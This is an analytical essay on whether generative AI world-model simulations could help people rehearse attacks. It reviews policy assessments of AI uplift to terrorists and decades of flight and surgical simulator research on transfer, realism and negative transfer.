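# How much could realistic AI simulations help people planning attacks?

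## What would it mean for a simulation to help an attack planner?

Generative AI systems can now simulate places and people that a user can interact with. Developers already use this technology to train and test robots and self-driving cars. Some security analysts worry that attack planners could use it to rehearse. An attack planner here means anyone preparing a deliberate harmful operation, from a lone individual to a state. Whether rehearsing in a simulation would help, and by how much, depends on how people learn, what they could already do, and how good the simulation is.

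Researchers who study the misuse of AI measure this kind of help as uplift, which is how much better a person performs with access to an AI system than without it. The baseline is the tools and information people already have, and an uplift figure means little without it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 per cent of learner drivers who study only from a handbook pass their test, while 60 per cent pass if they can also practise with an AI system. The uplift is ten percentage points. If every learner also had a good instructor, perhaps 80 per cent would pass without the AI system and 82 per cent with it. The same system would then provide an uplift of only two points.

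A simulator imitates a real situation and responds to what its user does. In an engineered simulator, such as an ordinary driving simulator, engineers write the rules for braking and skidding and check them against measurements of real cars. A generative world model is an AI system that learns from recorded data to predict how a scene changes in response to actions, and generates the result. When the user presses a key to turn left, for example, the model generates the next view of the street. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, contrasts this with commercial games, whose developers program gravity and collisions. In a generative world model such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, any physics is a by-product of training, so there are no written rules to check. Other world models predict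 only in abstract numbers and never generate a picture, so a robot can use them to plan but a person can't practise in them.

Transfer is the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another. If ten hours in a driving simulator make a learner stall less often on a real road, the practice has transferred. When practice makes real performance worse, the effect is called negative transfer. For example, a learner who gets used to a simulator's soft brake pedal may brake too hard in a real car.

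A learner needs some tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by doing that written instructions do not fully convey. A manual can describe the point at which a clutch begins to bite, but drivers learn to find it by pressing the pedal. Simulations deserve separate treatment from chatbots because chatbots mostly supply instructions, while simulations offer something closer to practice. How much closer depends on the skill, since a world model that runs on a screen cannot reproduce the feel of a pedal.

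### Training, prediction and contingencies

"Rehearsing in a simulation" can mean at least three things. The simulation might train a person's skills, predict whether a plan would work, or expose the planner to contingencies, which are events during an operation that the plan did not assume.

A simulation can help people predict outcomes, build skills or notice overlooked problems without doing all three, as some harmless examples show. A city's traffic model can predict how long a journey will take at rush hour, but it doesn't teach anyone to steer. A driving simulator with crude graphics may get a learner into the habit of checking the mirrors, though it can't forecast journey times. A fire drill with one staircase taped off makes office workers notice that their usual route can fail, but it builds little skill and doesn't show how a fire would spread.

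Each kind of help needs its own evidence. To show that a simulation trains people, an experimenter has to compare people who practised in it with similar people who did not, using the real task or something very close to it. Rising scores inside the simulation aren't enough, because users also learn the simulation's quirks. A user's feeling of being better prepared isn't enough either.

A simulation used for prediction can help without teaching anyone a skill. The evidence that it works is a record of its forecasts compared with what happened. For example, a removal firm might use software to simulate whether a sofa will go up a staircase. The firm can start to rely on the software once it has been right about a few hundred staircases, and will want to know separately how often it approves a sofa that then gets stuck. An attack planner is badly placed to build such a record. Someone who intends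 a single operation has no past results to check the forecasts against, and may not find out that a forecast was wrong until it is too late to use the information.

A simulation may expose people to some contingencies and omit others. A traveller could practise a rail journey through a hundred simulated delays and still have no plan for a strike, because the simulation contained no strikes. The traveller could not discover this gap from the simulation alone. An evaluator would therefore need a list of what disrupts the real activity, drawn from a source other than the simulation, and would then have to test whether people who had met some surprises coped better with others.

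A good result for one function is therefore weak evidence about the others. Some of the published disagreement about "AI simulation" is between analysts who are talking about different things.

### What planners can already rehearse

Lone individuals start with the least. They have public information, commercial games and whatever they can practise alone, with no colleague to play another part and no experienced person to correct them. In December 2025, Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2025), pointed out that players can already enact a massacre in Roblox, an online game popular with children. Hall raised this as a sign of how far life has moved online, and offered no evidence that such play makes anyone more capable. Such games still belong in the baseline, so a generative simulation would have to improve on them to provide uplift.

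Small groups can talk a plan through, divide up the roles and criticise one another, which is already a low-tech form of simulation. Unlike a handful of novices, a group with an experienced member or a larger organisation behind it has someone to correct its mistakes, so it would probably gain less from an AI system that did the same.

A generative world model would help a state plan an attack only if it added something to what the state already has. States have trained staff, exercises, test sites and engineered simulators. Their weapons programmes have long used computer modelling, as Tran notes, with classified software that specialists build for one domain at a time and validate against decades of test data.

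Based only on what attackers can already do, one would expect simulations to help lone individuals most and established military powers least. But a person with little experience is also poorly equipped to notice where a simulation is wrong, and so may be unable to tell good practice from bad, whereas a state can check the simulation against its own measurements and discard the parts that fail. How far this offsets the individual's greater room for improvement is an empirical question.

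### Published positions on AI and attack capability

Tran makes the most direct case that simulation could matter, arguing that it "loosens the link between capability and physical access". On this account, few actors have been able to simulate weapons credibly because doing so has required physical access to test the real system and years of expertise to build the software. A robust world model could ease both constraints, because a single model that had learned how physical systems generally behave might replace many specialised tools. Data and computing power would then be the scarce resources, and less capable states could develop advanced weapons faster.

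This argument is about prediction, specifically whether engineers could learn from a model what they now learn from tests. It leaves open whether a person who practised in a generated scene would perform better afterwards. It also depends on the model being robust, and Tran grants that empirical validation would still be necessary and that what an agent learns in a simulation may not carry over to reality. The primer reports no experiment on uplift and states that no comprehensive assessment of world models' national security implications exists yet.

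Some terrorism scholars accept that generative AI speeds up certain work, especially propaganda, but find limited evidence that it has significantly increased terrorists' operational capabilities. They argue from history that terrorists tend to choose cheap, reliable and readily available methods, and that earlier warnings about cyberterrorism far exceeded what happened. They add that focusing on hypothetical threats diverts attention from actual ones. The history is a good reason not to assume that attackers will adopt the most advanced technology. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would adopt a tool that becomes cheap and simple, as chatbots have and generated simulations might.

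An earlier sceptical study, *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?* (Wells, 2024), judged that AI's benefits to terrorists outside propaganda "appear overstated". Wells thought the AI of the time was so prone to inaccurate or invented answers that relying on it for research seemed as likely to hinder an attack planner as to help. That judgement concerned the systems of early 2024 and may not hold for those of late 2026. But inaccuracy can also hinder a planner who relies on a simulation, where an error may be harder to spot than a false sentence. Wells also expected generative AI to let many more individuals create or modify games, but was worried about recruitment and the difficulty of moderating so many small platforms, and did not mention rehearsal.

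Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues the other side in *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense in September 2026. He complains that AI companies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while terrorists kill thousands of people a year by conventional means. He argues that technical incompetence and poor logistics spoil many attacks, and that easier access to information can make up for these weaknesses, especially for lone attackers and small cells without a larger organisation behind them. The commentary is about chat assistants and does not discuss simulation.

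Brobst supports the claim partly by comparing past attacks of a similar type but very different death tolls, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the attacks differed in other ways too, and poor logistics is not always due to a lack of information. Brobst also lists extremist groups and individuals that have turned to AI for help. These cases show that extremists use AI, but they don't establish uplift, because nobody observed what the same people would have managed with a search engine. An absence of known cases would also be weak evidence against uplift, since attacks are rare and investigators may not learn which tools a planner consulted.

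In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) calls it "an open question" how much practical assistance generative AI can give attack planners. Gains might be incremental rather than dramatic, and would probably matter more to lone attackers, who could use a chatbot in place of a specialist contact. Against this, Hall weighs the models' false answers, their built-in restrictions and the planners' fear of detection. Press reports on the review in 2025 gave the impression that Hall had dismissed the threat as theoretical, but the phrase "purely theoretical use cases" comes from a case against new legislation, which Hall presents as something "some will say, plausibly". Hall also mentions an immersive three-dimensional re-enactment of an attack, but as a possible form of propaganda, and considers whether it might radicalise viewers, not whether it might train them.

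Part of that assessment is out of date. Hall knew of only one case anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have conversed about planning an attack, but Allen (2025) pointed out in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* that several more had come to light by December 2025. Hall's later remarks sound more concerned about technology, but they don't quantify how much it helps planners. Hall's December 2025 speech mentioned "new attack methodologies" among the opportunities technology gives adversaries. In another speech, *Online Content or Online Emotion* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2026), Hall called gaming relevant to recruitment and to the re-enactment of massacres, though the speech was about emotional manipulation. Hall (2026) promised a final annual report on the digital dimensions of terrorism in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*. Rupert Jones has since succeeded Hall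 (Home Office, *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed*, 2026).

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave a more recent official warning in an annual threat speech on 13 October 2026. He spoke of "terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies" (quoted in Adler, 2026, *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*). Hall's 2025 report mostly covered what generative AI could do for attack planners in principle, whereas McCallum described something terrorists were already trying to do. The quoted remark does not quantify how much AI has helped them.

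## When does practice in a simulator improve real performance?

Most of what researchers know about simulator practice comes from pilots and surgeons. Both professions have trained in simulators for decades and have good reason to check that the practice works before trainees fly real aircraft or operate on patients. The experiments described below tested practice in older kinds of simulator, usually with an instructor present, and none used a generative world model.

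### Measuring transfer

In the standard experiment, one group practises in the simulator before or alongside the real task, while a control group practises only the real task. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for US Air Force researchers, gives two ways to express the result. Let C be the hours of real practice that the control group needs to reach a set standard, X the hours of real practice that the simulator group needs to reach the same standard, and S the hours that the simulator group spent in the simulator. Then:

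Percentage transfer = 100 × (C − X) / C

Transfer effectiveness ratio = (C − X) / S

Suppose learner pilots need 10 hours in the air without simulator practice, and 7 hours after 5 hours in a simulator. The percentage transfer is 100 × (10 − 7) / 10, or 30 per cent. The transfer effectiveness ratio is (10 − 7) / 5, or 0.6, so each simulator hour saved an average of 36 minutes of flying. If the simulator group had needed more than 10 hours in the air, both figures would be negative. This is called negative transfer.

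As Payne points out, the percentage does not account for the time spent in the simulator. If the learners had needed 30 simulator hours to save the same 3 hours of flying, the percentage would still be 30, but the ratio would fall to 0.1. Researchers can also count attempts or errors instead of hours, so two published ratios do not always use the same units.

Neither formula works without a control group, because beginners improve with almost any practice and an experimenter needs to know how fast they would have improved without the simulator. *Synthetic Flight Training Revisited* (Williges, Roscoe and Williges, 1972) reviewed the early research on flight trainers and found that many evaluations had no control group but still estimated how much flying time the trainers saved.

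### Why each further hour saves less

*The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (Povenmire and Roscoe, 1972) measured how the saving in flight hours changes as simulator time increases. The University of Illinois study randomly assigned beginners on a private pilot course to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the Link GAT-1, a ground trainer for light aircraft, alongside lessons in a Piper Cherokee. It then recorded how many flight hours each student needed to pass the final flight check.

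| Hours in trainer | Average flight hours to pass | Flight hours saved | Ratio over all trainer hours | Ratio for the added hours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more flying time than they took. This is possible because an instructor on the ground can stop the exercise, correct a mistake and repeat the manoeuvre at once. Each of the next four hours saved about 25 minutes of flying, and each of the last four saved about 10 minutes. Presumably the students soon learned most of what the trainer taught well, and extra hours could not make up for what it lacked.

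A ratio therefore means little without the number of trainer hours it covers. The same trainer scored 1.72 or 0.68 depending on how many hours the experimenters gave students in it. Povenmire and Roscoe also calculated when a flying school should stop adding trainer hours. An hour in the trainer cost $16 and an hour in the aeroplane $22, so another trainer hour was worth paying for only if it saved at least 16/22, or 0.73, of a flight hour. The saving fell below that between the fourth and fifth trainer hours.

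The experiment was small, and the averages cover only the 46 of 65 students who passed. On the main measure, the groups differed by more than chance would easily explain. Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated when each student's skill reached a fixed standard. The average savings were almost the same as on the main measure, but individual students varied so much that chance could easily have produced the differences between groups (p = 0.29). Some studies in Carretta and Dunlap's 1998 review of military flight simulation lend some support to the shape of the curve, as they found improvement up to about 25 simulated missions and a plateau after that.

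How a school uses a trainer also seems to matter. In a 1969 experiment by the same researchers, 11 hours in the GAT-1 saved 11 hours of flying, but in the later experiment the same number saved only about 7. Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that by then the instructors had lost their enthusiasm for a machine that often broke down and were keeping it for days when the weather was too bad to fly. The difference could also be due to chance.

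Hours saved is an awkward measure for someone planning a single operation, because it is meant for learners who go on to practise the real task. Even the students with 11 hours in the trainer needed almost 38 hours in the air before they passed, so the trainer shortened their real practice but did not come close to replacing it. A transfer effectiveness ratio doesn't measure how well simulator practice prepares a person who gets only one real attempt.

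### What the flight studies found

In a meta-analysis, Hays and colleagues (1992) statistically pooled the results of military research from 1957 to 1986. The analysis covered 26 experiments, 19 with jets and seven with helicopters (Neal, Fussell and Hampton, 2020, *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*). According to *Simulation-Based Training*, a trade article from Chief Learning Officer, more than 90 per cent of the jet comparisons favoured training that combined simulator and aircraft over training in aircraft alone. This is good evidence that simulators usually help jet pilots, but little evidence of how much they help, because counting favourable comparisons gives small and large benefits equal weight.

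Rantanen and Talleur's 2005 review, *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, covered 19 studies from 56 years of research. The results varied so much that they could draw no unambiguous conclusion about how best to use ground trainers. They attributed this to the many variables that affect flight training and the difficulty of doing sound research on it. Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty (2006), in *Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots*, report two of the review's more specific findings. Trainers without a view outside the cockpit became less cost-effective after about ten hours, and studies of flying by instruments gave much the same results as studies of flying by sight.

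Single experiments give a better idea of the size of the benefit. Stewart and colleagues (2000), as described by Macchiarella and colleagues, compared ten novice pilots who practised eight manoeuvres in a fairly basic simulator with 21 novices who had no simulator. The practice helped with all eight manoeuvres. Overall, each attempt in the simulator saved about half an attempt in the air (a transfer ratio of 0.55).

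Macchiarella and colleagues randomly assigned 38 beginners either to train entirely in aeroplanes or to do 60 per cent of their training in a modern simulator. Students in the simulator group had to perform each task to the official standard in the simulator before they tried it in an aeroplane. The researchers found significant transfer to the aeroplane for most of the 34 tasks. For the preflight inspection, the simulator group needed an average of 1.4 attempts in the aeroplane, compared with 3.6 for the group that trained only in aeroplanes.

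### What the medical studies found

The best-known surgical trial, *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues, 2002), is also one of the smallest. It randomly divided 16 trainee surgeons at Yale into two groups of eight. Both groups continued their normal training, but one also practised on a virtual reality simulator, where they positioned a sphere inside a virtual box and touched it with a simulated surgical instrument. They practised until they had matched a standard set by four experienced surgeons twice in a row, which took three to eight sessions of about an hour.

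Every trainee then helped remove a real patient's gallbladder by keyhole surgery. Neither the supervising surgeon nor the two reviewers who scored the videos for eight kinds of error knew who had used the simulator. The simulator group averaged 1.19 errors per operation and the control group 7.38. The simulator group was also 29 per cent faster, though that difference was not statistically significant. The difference in speed could not explain the sixfold difference in errors, even though the reviewers scored each minute separately, which gave slower surgeons more chances to be marked for errors.

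This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The trainees practised under supervision, towards a standard set by experts, and the experimenters tested them on one stage of one operation. An "error" meant a departure from good technique, whether or not it harmed the patient.

Later trials of the same operation had mostly similar results. Humm, Mohan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 18 randomised trials, including Seymour's, in *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance*. Trainees who used virtual reality finished about eight minutes sooner than those who had no extra training. They also scored higher on one of two common rating scales, with no significant difference on the other. Virtual reality did not significantly outperform other simulators, such as physical boxes for practising keyhole techniques, but only five trials made that comparison.

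*Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) is a much broader review. It pools 609 studies with 35,226 trainees, covering tools that range from computer simulators to mannequins and cadavers. To combine results from different tests, it converts each one to an effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means that the average trained person does better than about 69 per cent of untrained people.

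| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Effect size, all studies | Effect size, randomised trials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 118 | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Speed in a test setting | 210 | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| Technique in a test setting | 426 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Quality of the finished work in a test setting | 54 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| Speed with real patients | 20 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Other behaviour with real patients | 50 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
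| Effects on patients | 32 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The effects on patients, such as complications and survival, are less than half the size of the effects on test scores. In the randomised trials, the effect of 0.37 would put the average simulator-trained clinician's results ahead of about 64 per cent of those from untrained colleagues. Some shrinkage is expected because a patient's recovery depends on much besides one trainee's skill. The rows of the table come from different studies, so they do not show how one group's advantage changed over time.

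The randomised column deserves more trust than the one beside it, because two-thirds of the 609 studies had no separate control group and only compared trainees before and after practice. Results also varied widely between studies, and differences in how the simulators were used explained little of the variation. Still, only 4 per cent of the outcomes failed to show a benefit, and Cook and colleagues questioned the need for more studies comparing simulation with no training.

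Reviews from 2025 and 2026 add trials of test performance but little evidence about patients. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* (2026) pooled 30 randomised trials with 1,247 participants and found an effect size of 0.82 on surgical skill. Only three reported any results for patients. *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair* (2026) found 24 publications, none of which showed that skills carried over to real operations.

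### How often researchers test the real task

Many studies of whether simulator practice transfers never test people on the real task. Aviation researchers call it true transfer when they test people in a real aircraft, and quasi-transfer when they test them in a simulator. Neal and colleagues found 26 aeroplane studies published since 2004, of which 16 tested people only in a simulator. In the medical studies that Cook and colleagues pooled, experimenters usually measured skill on the simulator trainees had practised on. Only 14 per cent of the measurements of technique used a different kind of simulation. Of the 18 gallbladder trials, 11 tested trainees on pigs or pig organs and seven tested them in an operating theatre.

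Testing trainees on the training simulator is understandable, since it would be unsafe to give an untrained control group an aeroplane or a patient. But such a test cannot detect negative transfer caused by the simulator's own errors. In one of the gallbladder trials, by Våpenstad and colleagues in Norway in 2017, the results on pig organs favoured the trainees who had received no extra training, whereas a test on the simulator might have shown the opposite.

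Simulator scores also don't reliably predict who will do well outside the simulator. *Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology* (2025) describes one study in which simulator scores predicted how well surgeons later joined the bladder to the urethra in real operations. In another study, scores did not correlate significantly with how well trainees removed a pig's kidney.

Even the true-transfer studies may somewhat overstate how much simulators help. Payne advised researchers to design for the largest transfer effect they could demonstrate, for example by avoiding delays between simulator and aircraft sessions. This approach is reasonable for testing whether a simulator can help at all, but less useful for predicting how people will perform a real task months after practising alone. Williges and colleagues complained in 1972 that researchers had generally ignored how long simulator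 learning lasts.

### Which tasks transfer best

Transfer is most dependable when the practised task and the real one make the same demands. Psychologists call this near transfer, and call it far transfer when the two tasks differ substantially. Seymour's trial shows that near transfer does not require the two tasks to look alike. Trainees practised with a sphere in a box, which looks nothing like a gallbladder, but they had to guide long instruments with both hands while watching a screen, as they would in surgery. This does not show whether a more realistic picture would have taught them more.

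Far transfer, in which people practise one task and perform a different one, is much less certain, even between operations that seem closely related. Cook and colleagues found negative effects on technique in a few studies, and in two of those studies people trained for one operation and were tested on another. In a 2018 trial by Yang and colleagues, described in *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training* (2026), one group practised removing an appendix before practising on gallbladders, and the other group did the reverse. When both groups removed a simulated gallbladder, those who had started with the appendix moved their instruments more efficiently, but they were not significantly faster or safer.

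Procedures seem to transfer well, as the preflight inspection suggests, because the steps and their order are the same in the simulator and in reality. Physical skills transfer when the simulator supplies the cues that people rely on in reality. In one experiment that Williges and colleagues describe, students who practised selected manoeuvres in an early Link trainer needed 28 per cent fewer attempts to master them in the air. In another, two or four hours in an early Link trainer made no significant difference to how soon students were ready to fly solo. Flying solo requires landing, and that trainer did not show the view that pilots use to land.

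A simulator may also help beginners without teaching them to handle the controls. In *Computer-based simulation as an adjunct to Ab initio flight training* (1998), one group of novices practised on a desktop computer with realistic flight controls and another with only the keyboard. Both groups later flew better than novices who had not used a computer. The keyboard group can't have learned the feel of the controls, so the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps learning what to pay attention to and in what order.

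Practising the parts of a task separately does not fully prepare people to do them together. A pilot has to fly, navigate and talk on the radio at the same time, and Williges and colleagues report that trainers for single parts of the job often give no practice in dividing attention between them. Pilots then need further training to combine the parts. An operation that requires several people to act together under pressure would presumably raise the same problem, even if nothing unforeseen happened.

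How much real practice a simulator can replace depends on the trainee's experience. Williges and colleagues cite 1969 studies by Trans World Airlines and American Airlines that found experienced pilots could qualify on a new type of jet entirely in a simulator. Those pilots already knew how to fly and had to learn only what was different about the new aircraft, whereas the beginners in Illinois still needed dozens of hours in the air. A simulator may therefore come closest to replacing real practice for people who already have most of the skills. Established organisations employ more such people, which complicates the expectation that simulations would help lone individuals most.

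## Does a more realistic simulator train people better?

The trainee surgeons who learned from a sphere in a box give some reason to doubt that practice transfers better the more closely a simulator resembles the real thing, but nobody in that trial practised on a more realistic simulator. Other researchers have compared more and less realistic simulators directly, and whether more realism helps depends partly on which kind they varied.

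Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator looks, sounds and feels like the real thing. Functional fidelity is how closely its responses to the user's actions match those of the real thing. A simulator can have one without the other. A learner driver who sits behind an unconnected steering wheel and watches a film shot through a windscreen has a realistic view, but steering has no effect. Another learner might use a laptop to steer a grey rectangle that looks nothing like a car but needs the same distance to stop on a wet road as a real one.

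### Simulators that move

Motion is the most thoroughly tested form of physical fidelity. Many flight simulators stand on hydraulic legs that tilt and shake the cabin, so that pilots feel as if the aeroplane were moving. The argument for paying for this goes back to 1901, when the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that skills transfer best when practice and reality share the elements that performance depends on. If pilots fly partly by what they feel, a simulator that doesn't move leaves out something they need.

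Vaden (2002), in *The Effect of Simulator Platform Motion on Pilot Training Transfer*, found 11 experiments that compared training with and without simulator motion, seven of which reported enough figures to pool. The average effect size was 0.16 in favour of motion, which would put the average pilot trained with motion ahead of about 56 per cent of those trained without it. No benefit would be 50 per cent. With so few studies, the true effect could easily be zero. An earlier review pooled five experiments and found a small effect in the opposite direction, mostly because of one large study that Vaden left out of the main analysis for lack of data.

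Motion often helps pilots fly better in the simulator. In a 1979 experiment that Vaden describes, 90 qualified pilots practised with full motion, limited motion or none. Those without motion flew less accurately in the simulator, but the three groups did equally well in the aircraft.

The US Federal Aviation Administration and the Volpe Center, a government transport research centre, ran a series of experiments on manoeuvres that they expected to depend on motion. In *Transfer of Training from a Full-Flight Simulator*, Sparko, Bürki-Cohen and Go compared two groups of 20 pilots who had each flown fewer than 500 hours. One group trained in a full flight simulator on moving legs, and the other in a fixed trainer whose seats vibrated and moved up and down. Both groups practised engine failures during take-off, and landings on one engine in bad weather. They repeated these manoeuvres in the full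 simulator, usually the next day. By then the two groups flew equally precisely, although they had handled the controls differently during training.

Three earlier studies in the series used one full simulator with its motion switched on or off and found no differences that the researchers thought would matter in practice. In one of them, pilots who trained without motion took 0.39 seconds longer to press the rudder pedal after an engine failure. The delay disappeared once they flew with motion.

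The comparison of the two trainers has limits. The pilots took the test in the full simulator, not an aeroplane, though this should have favoured the group that had trained in it. With 20 pilots in each group, Sparko and colleagues could not rule out a difference of about half a second in how quickly pilots reacted to one of the engine failures. The cheaper trainer was also quite sophisticated, with a view as wide as the full simulator's. The experiments therefore show that pilots can do without one expensive kind of realism when the rest of the simulator is good.

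### Realism and the training programme

Stewart, Johnson and Howse (2008) reviewed the wider evidence in *Fidelity Requirements for Army Aviation Training Devices*, a report for the US Army Research Institute. They concluded that research did not support the common belief that more realism means better training, and that how instructors use a simulator matters more than how realistic it is.

One of their examples is a trainer for refuelling a B-52 bomber in flight. It had a detailed cockpit, a moving base and a good display by the standards of about 1980. When every pilot got a fixed five or seven sessions, the training had little overall effect on performance in the aircraft. The researcher, Robert Nullmeyer, then had pilots practise until they could stay connected to the tanker for three minutes without an error. After this change, copilots training to become aircraft commanders needed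 40 per cent fewer flights to reach the required standard. The trainer was the same, so its realism cannot explain the improvement. Slower learners presumably got more practice under the new rule, which may explain much of the gain.

Stewart and colleagues also warn against judging a simulator by whether pilots like it. Pilots tend to rate simulators by how closely they resemble the aircraft. In one study, students who learned in a cheap instrument trainer rated it higher than instructors did. Buyers often rely on such ratings because they have no measurements of how well the training transfers to the aircraft.

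### The debate in medicine

In *The Minimal Relationship Between Simulation Fidelity and Transfer of Learning*, Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared realistic medical simulators with simple ones. Trainees learned to recognise heart sounds, perform surgical techniques or manage emergencies such as a cardiac arrest. They improved with both kinds of simulator, but those who used the realistic ones did only 1 to 2 per cent better on average, and the difference was rarely statistically significant.

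Drawing on a review of medical simulation, *Reconsidering Fidelity in Simulation-Based Training* (Hamstra et al., 2014) proposed that medical educators stop using the word "fidelity". It suggested separating physical resemblance from "functional task alignment", meaning how well the simulator's workings match the demands of the real task, and recommended that designers concentrate on functional task alignment.

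A recording of heart sounds played through headphones, for example, looks nothing like a patient, but it contains the sound that the student has to recognise. A lifelike mannequin adds a chest, a face and a bed, none of which helps anyone tell one murmur from another. Norman and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the view that some details must be accurate. A simple simulator can work as well as a realistic one if it keeps the details that students need to learn the skill.

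### Experienced trainees and perceptual skills

Defenders of realism reply that it matters more for some people and some skills. Beginners may find a realistic scene overwhelming, while experienced trainees know which details to focus on and can learn from them. Stewart and colleagues found this plausible, but noted that there had been much theorising and little research on how people perform.

Doozandeh and Hedayati (2022), in *The Effect of Simulation Fidelity on Transfer of Training for Troubleshooting Professionals*, offer the best test so far. They reviewed 57 experiments, with 1,481 participants, on learning to find faults in electronic or mechanical systems. They classed abstract diagrams as low realism, two-dimensional pictures of the components as medium, and three-dimensional graphics, video or virtual reality as high. They also graded how well the training transferred, and the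 table counts the experiments they graded as highly successful.

| Trainees' prior skill | Low realism | Medium realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 of 4 | 7 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Medium | 1 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| High | 0 of 1 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| All | 2 of 8 | 13 of 27 | 17 of 22 |

Overall, more realistic simulators trained people better, and chance would not easily explain the pattern (p = 0.039). When Doozandeh and Hedayati tested each skill level separately, they found a significant relationship only for the most skilled trainees (p = 0.018), and concluded that these are the people who benefit from realism.

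The data support that conclusion only weakly. The row for skilled trainees contains only eight experiments from three studies, all of which used mechanical systems. Among trainees with low prior skill, the success rate also rises with realism, from one in four to ten in fourteen. That rise was not significant, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. That would require a direct test of the difference, and these numbers are probably too small for one.

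The overall benefit of realism, which conflicts with the findings from medicine, may be smaller than it looks. Some of the grades are based on researchers' verbal descriptions of how well training transferred, and a few studies tested people on a simulator they had trained on. Where studies reported enough figures, the effect size for high over medium realism was 1.51. After a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished, it fell to 0.39 and could have been zero. The effect size for high over low realism was very large, at 2.82, but it came from only three studies.

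It is also unclear which kind of realism helped. Doozandeh and Hedayati graded simulators by their appearance, but in fault-finding a more realistic picture often also shows more about how the system works. They suggest that a picture of a circuit can show which way the current flows, which an abstract diagram may leave out. A trainee who learned more from the picture may have benefited from that information rather than the picture's realism.

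The motion studies provide little evidence that realism is more useful to experienced trainees. According to Stewart and colleagues, experienced pilots prefer simulators with motion and fly better in them, but the motion doesn't make them fly the aircraft better afterwards. The Volpe Center's experiments tested both new and practising airline pilots, and motion made no important difference to either group.

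For perceptual skills, the evidence suggests that a cue matters when the task depends on it and nothing else in the simulator provides the same information. For example, the early Link trainer left out the view pilots needed for landing. Vaden also cites a 1983 study in which motion helped navy pilots learn to fly a helicopter away from a hover. But when an airliner loses an engine, its pilots can usually detect the swing from their instruments or the view outside, even if they cannot feel it.

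### How practice can make performance worse

Most of these experiments compared a simulator that supplied a cue with one that simplified it or left it out. Leaving something out usually just limits what people learn, but a simulator that responds wrongly can also teach them to do the wrong thing, which is how negative transfer arises.

The clearest cases of negative transfer occur when a familiar signal suddenly requires a different response. Stewart and colleagues imagine a country that swaps the meanings of red and green traffic lights overnight, causing experienced drivers to crash out of habit. They consider negative transfer rare outside the laboratory and "not worthwhile worrying" about with a validated flight simulator from a reputable manufacturer. However, the investigation of an airline crash seven years earlier gives some reason to worry.

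American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, crashed in New York shortly after take-off on 12 November 2001, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained the accident in *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004). The aeroplane had flown into wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind another aircraft. The first officer responded by pushing the rudder pedals fully one way and then the other, several times in about seven seconds. The aeroplane swung from side to side until the load on its tail fin reached about twice the maximum that designers expect in service, and the fin broke off. The turbulence was not dangerous, and the aeroplane would have steadied itself if the first officer had stopped using the pedals at any point before the fin broke.

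The investigators wanted to know why a qualified pilot would use the rudder like this, so they looked at a simulator exercise the first officer had probably practised several times since 1997. Instructors told pilots they were taking off behind a Boeing 747. The simulated aeroplane then rolled about 10 degrees one way and more than 90 degrees the other. To make sure it rolled that far, the airline had programmed the simulator to disable the pilot's controls until the aeroplane had tilted by 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. Pilots did not know this, and instructors told them to react quickly.

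This gave pilots a false picture of the danger. In the reports the NTSB examined, pilots of similarly large aircraft in wake turbulence usually estimated a tilt of 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60. The exercise also gave a false picture of how the aircraft responded to the controls. Six pilots repeated it for the investigators using four different combinations of wheel and rudder, and the average maximum tilt was between 104 and 107 degrees for each combination. A pilot could easily have concluded that large movements of the controls were necessary and had little immediate effect.

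At flight 587's speed, full rudder had a large effect. The NTSB thought the first officer might have blamed the resulting swing on turbulence, as the exercise had encouraged pilots to do, and pushed the opposite pedal to correct it. That would have caused another swing and another correction.

The simulator was physically realistic, and American Airlines' engineers maintained that the exercise stayed within the range of the simulator's flight data, but the most serious error came from how the airline had programmed the exercise. So an exercise can teach the wrong lesson even in a validated simulator. The NTSB suggested that simulators without motion, or simple computer displays, might be better for teaching pilots about such emergencies, because they were less likely to give them a false impression.

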